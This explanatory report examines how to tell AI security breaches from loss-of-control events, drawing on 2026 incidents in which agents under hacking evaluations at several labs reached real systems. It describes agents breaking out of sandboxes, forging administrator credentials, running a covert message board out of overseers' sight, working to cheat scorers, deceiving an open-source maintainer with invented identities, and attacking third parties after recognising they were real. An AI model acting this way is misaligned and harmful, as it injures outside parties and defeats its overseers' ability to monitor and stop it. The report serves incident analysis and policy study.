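# Where to draw the line between an AI security breach and a loss-of-control event

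## What counts as a breach, a misuse and a loss of control

An AI agent is an AI model that takes a series of actions with software tools, such as a web browser or a command line, without a person approving each step. Companies use agents to write code, answer mail and test the security of computer networks. Sometimes an agent enters a computer system without permission, which computer security specialists would call a security breach. If a person sent the agent there to do harm, it is also a misuse of AI. AI safety researchers may call the intrusion a loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop the AI system. The label affects whom a company has to notify, how soon, and what it has to fix.

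Suppose a company tells an agent to pass a hacking test. The agent infers that the answers are probably on another firm's servers, breaks in and takes them. OpenAI's models did something close to this to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that nobody had instructed them to. The outside firm lost the secrecy of its data, and the company that ran the test lost control over what the agent did, at least until someone noticed.

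Whether anyone lost more than that depends on how control is defined. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The paper also treats control as relative to who holds it and at what level, so one party can lose it while another keeps it. The testing company failed to keep one run of one agent within bounds, but it may have kept full command of its servers and could have switched the agent off. The firm whose data the agent took never had a way to do that.

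### Security breaches, outsiders and insiders

Security specialists classify damage to a computer system as harm to its confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means that only people entitled to read the data can read it. Integrity means that nobody improperly changes or destroys the data, and availability means that the system works when its users need it. An intruder who copies a customer list harms confidentiality, and one who locks the owner out of the list harms availability.

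The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) builds on these terms. One definition under NIST's *security incident* covers any occurrence that jeopardizes confidentiality, integrity or availability "without lawful authority", or that violates an organization's security or acceptable use policies. It makes no mention of an attacker or a motive. An agent's intrusion therefore counts whoever or whatever was behind it, and an agent that breaks its own operator's security rules may already have caused an incident before it touches anyone else's machine. (The operator is the organization that sets the agent to work and decides what it may do. It may or may not be the developer, which trained the model.)

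"Breach" has a narrower meaning in official American usage than in ordinary speech. NIST's definitions concern personal or otherwise sensitive information, and they include cases where an authorized user looks at such information for an unauthorized purpose. In ordinary speech, a security breach means accessing, changing or removing any data or systems without permission from whoever is entitled to give it.

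All of NIST's definitions of a breach open with the words "loss of control", meaning an organization's loss of control over its data. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) surveyed the phrase across industries for the AI safety organization Apollo Research and found other meanings. In aviation it can refer to an aircraft leaving its intended flight path, and in the car industry to a skid that takes the car off the driver's course. A security officer and an AI safety researcher can therefore agree that a company suffered a loss of control while meaning quite different events.

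Security specialists also distinguish outsiders from insiders. SecurityInfoWatch's *Why CISA's New Insider Threat Guidance Is a Call to Action* describes outsiders as having to break in, while insiders already have authorized access. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an insider threat as the threat that someone will use authorized access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to do harm. This definition covers a clerk who accidentally sends a sensitive file to the wrong address as well as a spy.

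An agent with a company account and a password looks like an insider, but CISA's definition refers to "any person". CISA's revised 2026 guide covers AI that outsiders use to deceive employees, but not agents that are themselves insiders. Several practitioners criticized this gap in SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026). One of them, Morey Haber of the security company BeyondTrust, sorts insider incidents into malicious, negligent and compromised, and warns that agents with broad permissions can act beyond their intended scope without any human intent. The agent in the hacking test does not fit neatly into the distinction between insiders and outsiders, because it was an insider to the company that ran it and an outsider to the firm it broke into.

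### Misuse, malfunction and misalignment

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) defines misuse as a user intentionally instructing an AI system to cause harm, against the developer's intent. For example, a man who tells an agent to wreck his former employer's payroll is misusing it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the research on AI risks, defines a malfunction as the failure of a system to operate as its developer or user intended. A malfunction can happen without anyone intending harm, as when an agent misreads the date on an invoice and pays it twice.

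Misalignment is harder to define. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as a model's propensity to use its abilities in ways that conflict with human intentions. Shah and colleagues use the word for cases in which an AI knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, as opposed to mistakes, in which the AI did not know that harm would follow. Suppose an operator asks an agent to repair a program that fails its quality checks. If the agent deletes the checks and reports that everything passes, and would do so again, that is misalignment under both definitions. A misaligned model may go a long time without harming anyone, because it may rarely meet a situation that brings out the tendency.

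Many of the disputed events began in capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Testers usually run these exercises in a sandbox, an environment that restricts what the agent can reach, for example by cutting it off from the internet. The agent is assigned to break into only the practice system, but it would use the same techniques to break into anything else. This makes it unusually hard to tell afterwards whether an agent misread its surroundings or disregarded them. Investigators look for clues in the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts, but this text may not show everything that influenced the action.

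### Loss of control, replication and self-exfiltration

Definitions of loss of control differ widely in how severe an event must be. *The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Chinese technology company Tencent, counts any action that the operator did not authorize, that changes something outside the agent and that no safeguard interrupts. In one of its test scenarios, an agent sorting a mailbox deletes messages it had no authority to delete. That deletion would not meet the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which reserves the term for scenarios in which nobody controls the AI systems any longer and there is "no clear path to regaining control".

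*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a paper on detecting loss-of-control events, quotes a policy practitioner who complained that the term "loss of control" covers a "very wide spectrum". The paper treats loss of control as a matter of degree, and as a property of the whole arrangement in which a model works. For example, a shop's pricing agent might set up dozens of scheduled tasks under several accounts. When the manager orders it to stop, it does, but the tasks keep changing prices, and for two days nobody can find them all. The shop has lost control in the ordinary sense, even though its agent obeyed the order.

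Autonomous replication means that an AI system copies itself to other computers and keeps itself running there without human help. *RepliBench*, a set of tests from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), divides this into four abilities. The system must obtain the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), install them on new machines, get the money or computing power to run them, and keep running on those machines while evading human control. An agent that rents a server with a stolen credit card, starts a copy of itself there and leaves the copy to do the same would be replicating autonomously. Models have already done parts of this in the laboratory. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) describes tests in which models, on instruction, copied a model to another machine and ran it there.

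Self-exfiltration is the narrower act of a model transferring its own weights out of secure storage. For example, a model working as a programmer at an AI company might hide its weights in a routine backup and send the backup to an outside account. AI alignment researcher Jan Leike, whose essay on the subject is quoted in *linkpost for jan leike on self exfiltration*, offered a rule of thumb for the near future: a developer controls a model if it runs on the developer's servers.

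By that rule, an agent that escapes from a sandbox has usually not escaped from its developer. Its commands may reach machines across the internet, but its weights stay in the developer's data center, and the commands stop if the developer stops running the model there.

### Why one event can carry several labels

An event counts as a breach because of what happened to a victim, as misuse because of a person's purpose, and as a loss of control because of the relation between people and a system. These criteria are different, so more than one term may apply to the same event.

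Suppose a criminal tells an agent to steal a hospital's patient records. The agent does so, spreads to a few hundred machines along the way, and keeps stealing from other hospitals after the criminal tells it to stop. The hospital has suffered a breach, the criminal has misused an AI system, and no one now controls that system. Shah and colleagues say their risk areas are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive", and mention a mixed case in which a misaligned AI recruits a malicious person to help exfiltrate its weights. Bollinger and colleagues distinguish more firmly between malicious use, where the AI is a tool and the threat actor is human, and loss of control, where the AI acts outside human direction. Their distinction fits the first and last hours of the hospital theft well enough, but the event changes from malicious use to loss of control somewhere in between.

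### Five invented cases

Some simpler cases help to separate the questions. Let Northgate be an imaginary AI developer and Pell Freight an imaginary trucking company.

An engineer at Northgate steals a model's weights by copying them onto a drive, then sells them. The model itself does nothing. Northgate is a victim, and anyone the buyer later attacks may be one too. Northgate can switch off its own copy but not the buyer's, and Leike thought that exfiltration was probably impossible to reverse because copies are easy to make and hard to track down. Northgate has lost control of the stolen copy, but the buyer still controls it and can turn it off at will.

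*A criminal directs an agent.* A criminal with a paid Northgate account tells Northgate's agent to break into Pell Freight and scramble the shipping records. The criminal used the agent to harm Pell. The criminal can stop the attack, and so can Northgate by closing the account, because the model runs on its servers. If the criminal had instead downloaded a model with freely available weights and run it at home, no developer could have stopped the attack.

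*An outsider hijacks a company's agent.* Pell's own agent reads delivery notices and books trucks. An attacker hides an instruction in one of the notices, and the agent sends out the customer list. The agent served the attacker's purpose using Pell's access, so nobody had to steal a password. Pell and its customers bear the harm. Pell can stop the agent by canceling its account, if someone notices. In Haber's terms, this is a compromised insider. Computer scientists call the underlying weakness the "confused deputy" problem. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), a paper on insuring losses that involve AI, describes it as an agent using legitimate authority in a way its operator did not intend.

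*An agent exceeds its instructions.* Pell asks the agent to delete duplicate bookings and tells it in writing to leave the live database alone. The agent deletes the live database and rebuilds it from scratch, and the trucks stand idle for a day. No outsider or criminal was involved. The agent's own actions harmed Pell, and Pell could have stopped it at any moment if anyone had been watching. Bollinger and colleagues report a real case from December 2025, in which a coding agent at Amazon Web Services deleted and rebuilt a production environment during a routine bug fix, causing a 13-hour outage.

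Pell's agent broke a written rule, but its account had permission to delete the database, so it is debatable what limit the agent crossed. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* holds that a written prohibition is not a control boundary if the agent's tools and credentials still allow the forbidden action. An insurer who takes that view will put much of the fault on Pell. The agent in the hacking test raises the same problem, except that it harmed a stranger.

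*A model copies itself out.* While working on Northgate's software, one of the company's models sends its own weights to a rented server and starts a copy there, without being asked to. The model acted, and Northgate was harmed first, just as it was by the engineer's theft, because a secret file has left the company. Northgate can shut down the original, but only the company that owns the rented server can shut down the copy, and Leike warned that the people who run such machines may be unresponsive or uncooperative. If the copy has made further copies, perhaps no one can stop them all. Leike also pointed out that somebody might instruct a model to exfiltrate itself, which would make the same transfer a misuse.

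### Five tests for drawing the line

People have used five tests to decide which of these events are losses of control. Under the direction test, an event is a loss of control if no person directed the harmful act. Under the recovery test, it is one only if people cannot readily regain control. Under the authorization test, it is enough that the agent crossed a limit its operator had set. Under the containment test, the event is a security failure if the technical limits around the agent did not hold. Under the knowledge and aim test, the answer depends on what the AI knew about the limit it crossed and what it was pursuing at the time.

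## The incidents of 2026 that raised the question

The incidents that people now argue over became public between July 16 and September 18, 2026. In each, testers measuring an AI model's hacking ability gave an agent a practice target and later found that it had gone after real targets. OpenAI's case is the largest and best documented, and it prompted the search that found four incidents at Anthropic.

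### What OpenAI was testing

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, the agent must exploit a specified flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a "flag", as in other capture-the-flag exercises. OpenAI runs such tests before releasing a model to decide what safeguards the release needs. To see a model's full abilities, it switched off the classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous hacking requests in its public products.

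Two models took part in the attack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to customers with its safeguards on. The other, a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, did most of the damage. OpenAI had trained it for persistence and for working alongside other agents.

The agents worked in sandboxes with no direct internet connection. They installed software through Artifactory, JFrog's package store, which OpenAI ran on its own machines. Artifactory could fetch packages from the internet for them. Many agents used the same Artifactory credential.

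OpenAI's August technical report traces the trouble to May 8, two months before the attack, when an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that depended on files it could not reach. It tried and failed to make Artifactory, a package store, fetch them. Four days later, another agent that was missing a different file left a note in Artifactory asking for it. Other agents found notes like this and added their own, turning the store into a message board. By May 26, agents had also found a flaw in Artifactory that let them reach the internet.

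OpenAI had several chances to catch this. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using Artifactory as a message board, as well as some forbidden internet access. On June 26, agents obtained administrator rights over Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run that was using the message board. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

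On July 4 the agents' traffic crashed Artifactory. Responders then discovered that agents had taken it over, so they shut it down, revoked the agents' credentials and closed the flaws they knew about. The rebuilding wiped the message board as a side effect. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the outage did not know about the board or understand why it mattered. Hacking tests resumed on July 7.

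### The attack on Hugging Face

Within about a day, the agents had made a new message board out of folder names and found a new way to reach the internet, through flaws in Artifactory that neither OpenAI nor JFrog had known about.

The most detailed independent account of the following days is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, all supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them used the unsanctioned board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13.

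Many of these agents had impossible tasks, because the flaw they had to exploit was not exploitable. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that came up on the board were among these 198, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents worked together to find a way to cheat the automatic scorer. One agent became a coordinator and gave the others hundreds of assignments.

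Some agents inferred that Hugging Face might store material related to the test. On July 10 one of them found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users exposed in a public dataset and posted them to the board. Early the next day an agent uploaded a dataset designed to make Hugging Face's servers expose secrets when they processed it. By that afternoon agents were running their own commands on those servers.

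Hundreds of agents then abandoned other projects to join the attack. METR estimates that about 700 took part. Of the 533 agents already established on the board when the attack began, more than 90% joined quickly, although a few agents declined.

The agents ran code on 41 of the servers that process datasets for Hugging Face, and took full control of at least one machine. They downloaded four private code repositories and some internal data, and collected credentials for the company's private network, cloud accounts and staff messaging system. They went from a single server to administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of machines managed as one) in less than 13 hours. They also copied some private test data into public datasets, where other agents could retrieve it.

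In a July 28 update to its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) reported that the agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four services other than Hugging Face, using one to relay traffic and another to store data. The agents also broke into an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open without a password, and attacked Hugging Face from there, but they did not breach Modal's own platform.

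METR's counts deserve some caution, though probably not much. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, with access to the message board's contents and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' reasoning and actions. They had to leave most of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, and their data missed a small part of the activity. OpenAI also had the right to redact non-public information, although METR states that nothing important was removed without disclosure. The investigation concentrated on July 7 to July 13, and OpenAI's own account is the main source for what happened before and after.

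### How the two companies found out

Hugging Face noticed the break-in first, through a monitoring system that uses a language model to sort real warnings from routine noise. The company cut off the agents' access on July 13.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, described an intrusion run "end to end" by an autonomous AI agent system, with a log of more than 17,000 events. The company had reported the attack to law enforcement but did not know which model was behind it. It wrote of an "attacker" who might have been using a hosted model with its safeguards broken or an open-weight model.

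OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, read the news of the intrusion and contacted the company on July 17 to ask whether the intruder had accessed any of OpenAI's data.

Two days later OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity involving Artifactory credentials. At first nobody connected this with Hugging Face. On July 20 OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and warned Hugging Face. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in, and that it had found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory while investigating. So for a week after Hugging Face shut the agents out, neither company knew whose agents they were.

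OpenAI announced its models' involvement on July 21 in a fairly short, preliminary account. It named GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model", and described the models as hunting for the test's solutions. OpenAI gave more detail in a presentation at the Black Hat security conference, and in a technical report and public summary published on August 26. METR published its findings the same day. It thought the agents had mostly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, a somewhat different motive from the one OpenAI first described.

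The August documents also describe the missed signals of May and June. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and conceded that some of the signals should have triggered an earlier response.

### The break-in at OpenAI itself

The alert of July 19 did not come from the attack on Hugging Face. It came from agents attacking OpenAI.

This had begun on July 9, when agents replaced a trusted piece of software in Artifactory's storage with their own version to try to get a test machine to run it. OpenAI found no sign that any machine did. On July 13, agents stole the key that Artifactory used to sign administrator credentials, which let them forge new ones.

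The most serious intrusions came on July 19. In one test run, agents used a recently published Linux flaw to take over the machine running their sandbox, then moved to connected systems. In another, agents running a different internal model found the stolen key material that earlier agents had left in a readable part of Artifactory, and used it to make themselves administrators again. The agents gained full control of a research cluster and access to tokens for the service where OpenAI keeps passwords and keys. They also opened network gateways that may have exposed some internal systems to the internet. OpenAI reports no effect on customer data or its products.

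Shutting everything down took ten days from the alert. In the first hours of July 20, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and began to rebuild the cluster. By July 23, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the research model's family and locked away its weights. They then found one more version of the model still in light use, and shut it down on July 29.

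### How Anthropic's search grew

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review its own hacking tests. Anthropic started the review on July 23 with 141,006 test runs in which its model, Claude, could have reached the internet. It suspended all its hacking tests that day, and by the next day it had identified three incidents.

On July 27 Anthropic wrote to the three organizations that its models had broken into. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed the break-in. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on July 30.

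In this first search, the AI agent Anthropic had assigned to find the relevant transcripts missed a batch. In August, while collecting material for METR's own review, staff found the missing batch, which contained a fourth incident, from January 2026.

Anthropic then searched a much larger set of about 481 million transcripts, which included training exercises, the logs of agents working under other agents, and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. In September Anthropic reported that the search had found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

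Dividing the four incidents by the 481 million transcripts would give a poor estimate of how often an agent in a hacking test goes wrong, because in most of the added transcripts the model had no reason to attack anyone. The search does make it less likely that Anthropic has overlooked another serious case, as long as the first scan picked up the right transcripts and Claude judged them well.

### Anthropic's four incidents

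All four incidents took place in capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills. In each prompt, Anthropic told the model that it had no internet access but did not limit where it could look for the flag. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the model did have internet access. Claude therefore did not have to break out of anything, whereas OpenAI's agents did.

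The models had been through their normal safety training but ran without the classifiers Anthropic uses in its public products. In each run, a single copy of Claude worked alone for between 10 and 34 hours. The four cases otherwise differ quite a lot.

Claude Opus 4.7's task was to attack a fictional company whose name matched a real website's address. In four runs, it had difficulty reaching the practice target, found the real company online and attacked that instead. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. According to Anthropic's September account, the model also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In all four runs, the model wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. Anthropic considered this the most serious harm of the first three incidents.

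Claude Mythos 5 harmed a company it had not set out to attack. It published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install their software, expecting the fictional company in the exercise to install it. It had to register an account first, and at one stage it looked for money to pay for a phone number. Fifteen real systems installed the package in the roughly one hour before PyPI's security systems removed it.

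Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security firms that deliberately install new packages to check them for malware. One firm's scanner leaked its credentials to Mythos 5, which used them to enter that firm's live database. The model kept going and was preparing another package when the session timed out.

The third model was an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5. When it could not reach its practice target, it scanned roughly 9,000 other targets on the internet and broke into one company's web application. It later worked out that the system was real and unrelated to the exercise, and stopped the attack without anyone telling it to. Anthropic then reran the episode from intermediate points, and the model continued the attack in most of the reruns, so its stopping the first time may have been luck.

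Anthropic has published the least about the January incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it tried and failed to abort its task. Anthropic's preliminary view is that this case was no worse than the others.

None of the four incidents involved agents coordinating with one another or, as far as Anthropic could find, trying to hide what they had done. In July the company mostly blamed the faulty set-up, and in September it put more weight on how the models had reasoned. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had been relying largely on one layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment, where it needed several. METR has since agreed to investigate all four incidents, with access to Anthropic's staff and to transcripts from outside the period in question.

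### A British test with the internet left on

The UK's AISI had its own incident in the last week of July. In this case, AISI had deliberately connected its agents to the internet so that they could download tools and work under the conditions a capable human attacker would have. It had also switched off the developers' classifiers.

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge on simulated networks, across seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Most of the 19 actions were part of one long effort by one Mythos 5 agent.

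That agent tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. The agent also sent files and messages to other people, trying to get them or their AI coding tools to run the contents.

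One agent left public messages on GitHub, which hosts the project, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found these messages and reused the accounts it had left behind. No human had set up this cooperation, just as nobody at OpenAI had set up the message board, but this case was far smaller.

AISI had not forbidden the agents from using the open internet or deceiving people. In some runs it had also misconfigured the task, which led the agent to conclude wrongly that it could succeed only by going beyond the exercise. The misconfiguration cannot fully explain the behavior, because agents did similar things in some runs where they had everything they needed.

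The activity lasted from July 25 until the morning of July 28, when AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI ended all the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour of the alert. It found no lasting harm to anyone outside AISI, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant. The agents never broke out of their sandbox or attacked AISI's own systems.

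### Meta and Google

Meta's case became public on August 5. Gold, in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, quotes a Meta spokesperson who blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, which also built Anthropic's tests. The misconfiguration gave Meta's Muse Spark model internet access, and the model exploited a security flaw in another company's systems. Mann, citing a person familiar with the matter, adds in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that the model changed those systems. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) contrasts the configuration errors at Meta and Anthropic with OpenAI's case, in which an agent found and exploited an unknown flaw to get online.

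Google confirmed on September 18 that its Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies in May. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) described Google as one of the only AI labs that had not yet disclosed a security lapse.

Irregular had run this test too. In one run Gemini guessed passwords until it got in, and in two others it used credentials exposed in public code, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). Irregular's explanation closely resembles that of the Opus 4.7 incident. The fictional company's name overlapped with a real internet address, and some of the test environments had unintended internet access. Google says the model caused no damage and stopped once it determined that the systems belonged to real companies. The company says it does not consider the behavior misalignment.

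The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google learned of the break-ins only at the end of July and did not think they required public disclosure.

The same contractor, Irregular, built the tests at Anthropic, Meta and Google, so these cases are weaker evidence of a widespread problem than the number of companies suggests. Irregular's mistakes gave all three developers' models the same opportunity, but models from all three took it.

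### The cases side by side

The table lists OpenAI's case as two incidents because the agents' attack on Hugging Face and their takeover of OpenAI's research cluster had different victims and came to light separately.

| Case | Instruction given | State of containment | Outside party harmed | Who detected it | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, July 2026 | Exploit a named flaw in practice software | No direct internet; agents broke out through unknown flaws | Hugging Face, and holders of accounts on other services | Hugging Face; OpenAI made the connection on July 20 | Hugging Face cut off access on July 13 |
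| OpenAI's agents in its own research cluster, July 2026 | Complete a hacking test | Agents broke out of the sandbox and forged administrator credentials | None reported | OpenAI's monitoring, July 19 | OpenAI stopped the tests, rebuilt the cluster and shut down the research model |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (early version), January 2026 | Capture the flag; "no internet access" | Internet open by mistake | Unnamed third parties | Anthropic, in August | Model tried to abort, could not, and then broke in |
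| Claude Opus 4.7 | Capture the flag; "no internet access" | Internet open by mistake | A company whose web address matched the fictional target's name | Anthropic, in July | Model recognized a real system and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Capture the flag; "no internet access" | Internet open by mistake | A security firm; 15 systems installed the package | PyPI removed the package; Anthropic found the incident in July | Session timed out while the model was preparing another package |
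| Anthropic's internal research model | Capture the flag; "no internet access" | Internet open by mistake | One company | Anthropic, in July | Model recognized a real system and stopped |
| AISI's test, July 2026 | Solve a challenge on a simulated network | Internet open on purpose; sandbox held | People and projects targeted; no lasting harm found | AISI's monitoring, July 28 | AISI ended all runs within about an hour |
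| Meta's Muse Spark | Complete a hacking test | Internet open by mistake | One unnamed company | Unclear | Unclear; Meta confirmed the breach on August 5 |
| Google's Gemini, May 2026 | Attack a fictional company | Internet open by mistake | Three companies; no damage, according to Google | Unclear; Google learned of it in late July | Model stopped, according to Google |

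## The view that what matters is who directed the AI

The direction test starts with whether a person directed an AI agent to break in. If someone did, the break-in is misuse and the agent was that person's tool. If nobody did, the agent acted on its own, and people may have lost control of it.

AI companies have built something like this test into their safety frameworks, which describe the most severe harms their models might cause and the protections the companies will add as the models become more capable. The frameworks mostly sort the harms by whether the threat comes from a person who misuses the model, the model itself, or a thief who takes the weights.

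### What the frameworks cover

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8 has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, where the danger comes from people. Anthropic wants developers to argue convincingly that their models will not make a catastrophe with these weapons much more likely, whether people use the product or steal the weights, which the policy mentions in the same phrase.

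Another threshold, for "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings", covers models that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and some ability to pursue goals and deceive. Anthropic is concerned about sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. For example, a model working inside an AI company might tamper with the training of its successor. The remaining threshold covers models that can automate or greatly speed up research, especially AI research. None of the four thresholds is about hacking or autonomous replication, although Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, included replication.

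Despite its name, the misalignment threshold covers more than sabotage on the model's own initiative. It applies if a model could carry out the sabotage when "directed toward this goal, either deliberately or inadvertently". It would therefore cover a model that a spy on the staff turned against the company, as well as one that picked up a bad goal by accident in training. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, classifies misalignment under autonomy but argues in a separate claim that the risk from "deliberately engineered misalignment" is low.

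Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines misuse risk as that of "threat actors using critical capabilities of deployed or exfiltrated models to cause harm". On this definition, someone who steals the weights and then attacks a hospital with them is simply another misuser. The framework groups misalignment with the automation of AI research. A model reaches the misalignment level when it understands its situation, and can get around basic oversight, well enough that Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Self-exfiltration gets one sentence, which notes that the security measures against theft also protect against a model exfiltrating itself. (The European Union's code of practice for AI developers also treats self-exfiltration as a security matter.)

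OpenAI's policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It puts autonomous replication on a secondary list of research subjects, and describes it as a model's ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown, gather resources and commit crimes that add up to severe harm. For this danger, the framework does not distinguish between a model that was told to do these things and one that did them on its own initiative.

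OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, shows how the company's practices fit new laws in California and Europe, while the older policy remains the foundation, according to the announcement (OpenAI, 2026). The framework has a category for loss of control, defined as risks from "the inability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This includes a model evading the controls of its developer or user, and "autonomous conduct" that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

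That last clause comes closest to a test based only on who directed the AI. Theft by an agent belongs under cyber offense if a criminal ordered it, and under loss of control if the agent acted unprompted. However, the list of crimes doesn't include breaking into a computer, so an agent that entered a stranger's server, looked around and left would count as loss of control only if it had also evaded somebody's controls.

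| | Anthropic, July 2026 | Google DeepMind, April 2026 | OpenAI, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | People using the product to cause catastrophic harm, mainly with chemical or biological weapons | "Threat actors" using a model's critical capabilities for weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation | No single definition; cyber offense includes lowering barriers for "malicious actors" |
| Stolen weights | A route to harm, named alongside use of the product | Part of the definition of misuse | A matter for the security program |
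| Autonomy | "Moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge" | Enough stealth and awareness of its situation to undermine human control | Three tiers, rising with a model's independence and ability to evade monitoring |
| Autonomous replication | No threshold | No threshold; one sentence on self-exfiltration | No tier of its own; the top loss-of-control tier includes gathering resources against resistance |
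| Misalignment | Sabotage that raises the odds of a later catastrophe | "Misaligned propensities reducing society's overall ability to manage AI risks" | One possible source of loss of control |

Other companies have drawn the lines differently. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, as first published in 2025, covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons but had no category for a model acting on its own. Microsoft's 2025 framework included one, called advanced autonomy.

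These documents will probably change again soon. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had announced in August that the *Preparedness Framework* no longer fit the systems it was building.

### Why the source of the threat matters

Suppose that Northgate, the imaginary developer, learns that its agent has scrambled Pell Freight's shipping records. If a customer ordered this, Pell can sue him, the police can charge him, and Northgate can close his account. If no customer ordered it, closing accounts will not help, and the same model may do it again while working for an honest customer.

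Naming a responsible person also fits current law. The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, targets people who intentionally enter computers without authorization. Prosecutors cannot charge a model, so they have to find a person with the necessary intent. If a criminal used an agent as a tool, prosecutors can treat the agent much like other hacking software. If nobody intended the intrusion, they may have no one to charge, and the victim's lawyers have to argue that the operator was careless.

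The division also matches how AI companies organize their work. Google DeepMind's possible measures against misuse include account moderation, user verification and the detection of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). For misalignment, it lists limits on what the model can access, monitoring, and further training. OpenAI has separate response plans for AI safety incidents and cybersecurity incidents. Catching a fraudulent customer and retraining a model often require different staff, so labeling a case by the source of the threat sends it to the right people.

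The evidence is also fairly easy to get, at least for a developer that hosts its own model. The developer can usually look up what the user asked for, which is simpler than inferring the model's goal from its chain of thought.

Outsiders have a harder time telling who directed an AI. Hugging Face's log of the July break-in recorded what the agents did on its servers, but OpenAI had the instructions, so Hugging Face could not tell whether a person had sent the agents. If someone runs a model with freely available weights at home, there may be no company that has the instructions.

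### Thresholds come before the event

Developers' safety frameworks are a poor guide to labeling an incident because they serve another purpose. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares the policies of twelve developers, includes capability thresholds among the common elements. A capability threshold is a point at which a model's abilities would pose a severe risk and require new protections. It helps a developer decide whether a model is safe to release, but it does not help an investigator classify something a model has already done.

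The timing of assessments makes this worse. Google DeepMind assesses a new model's critical capabilities before its first external release, and OpenAI applies its newer framework to models it has released and only "in some cases" to those it uses internally. But the break-ins of 2026 happened during hacking tests, including some that developers run to find out how dangerous a model is. OpenAI never meant to release the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. It was not monitoring that model at the time because, as chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained in Constantin's report, the company had underestimated it. Thresholds can fail in this way whenever a developer has to guess a model's abilities before measuring them.

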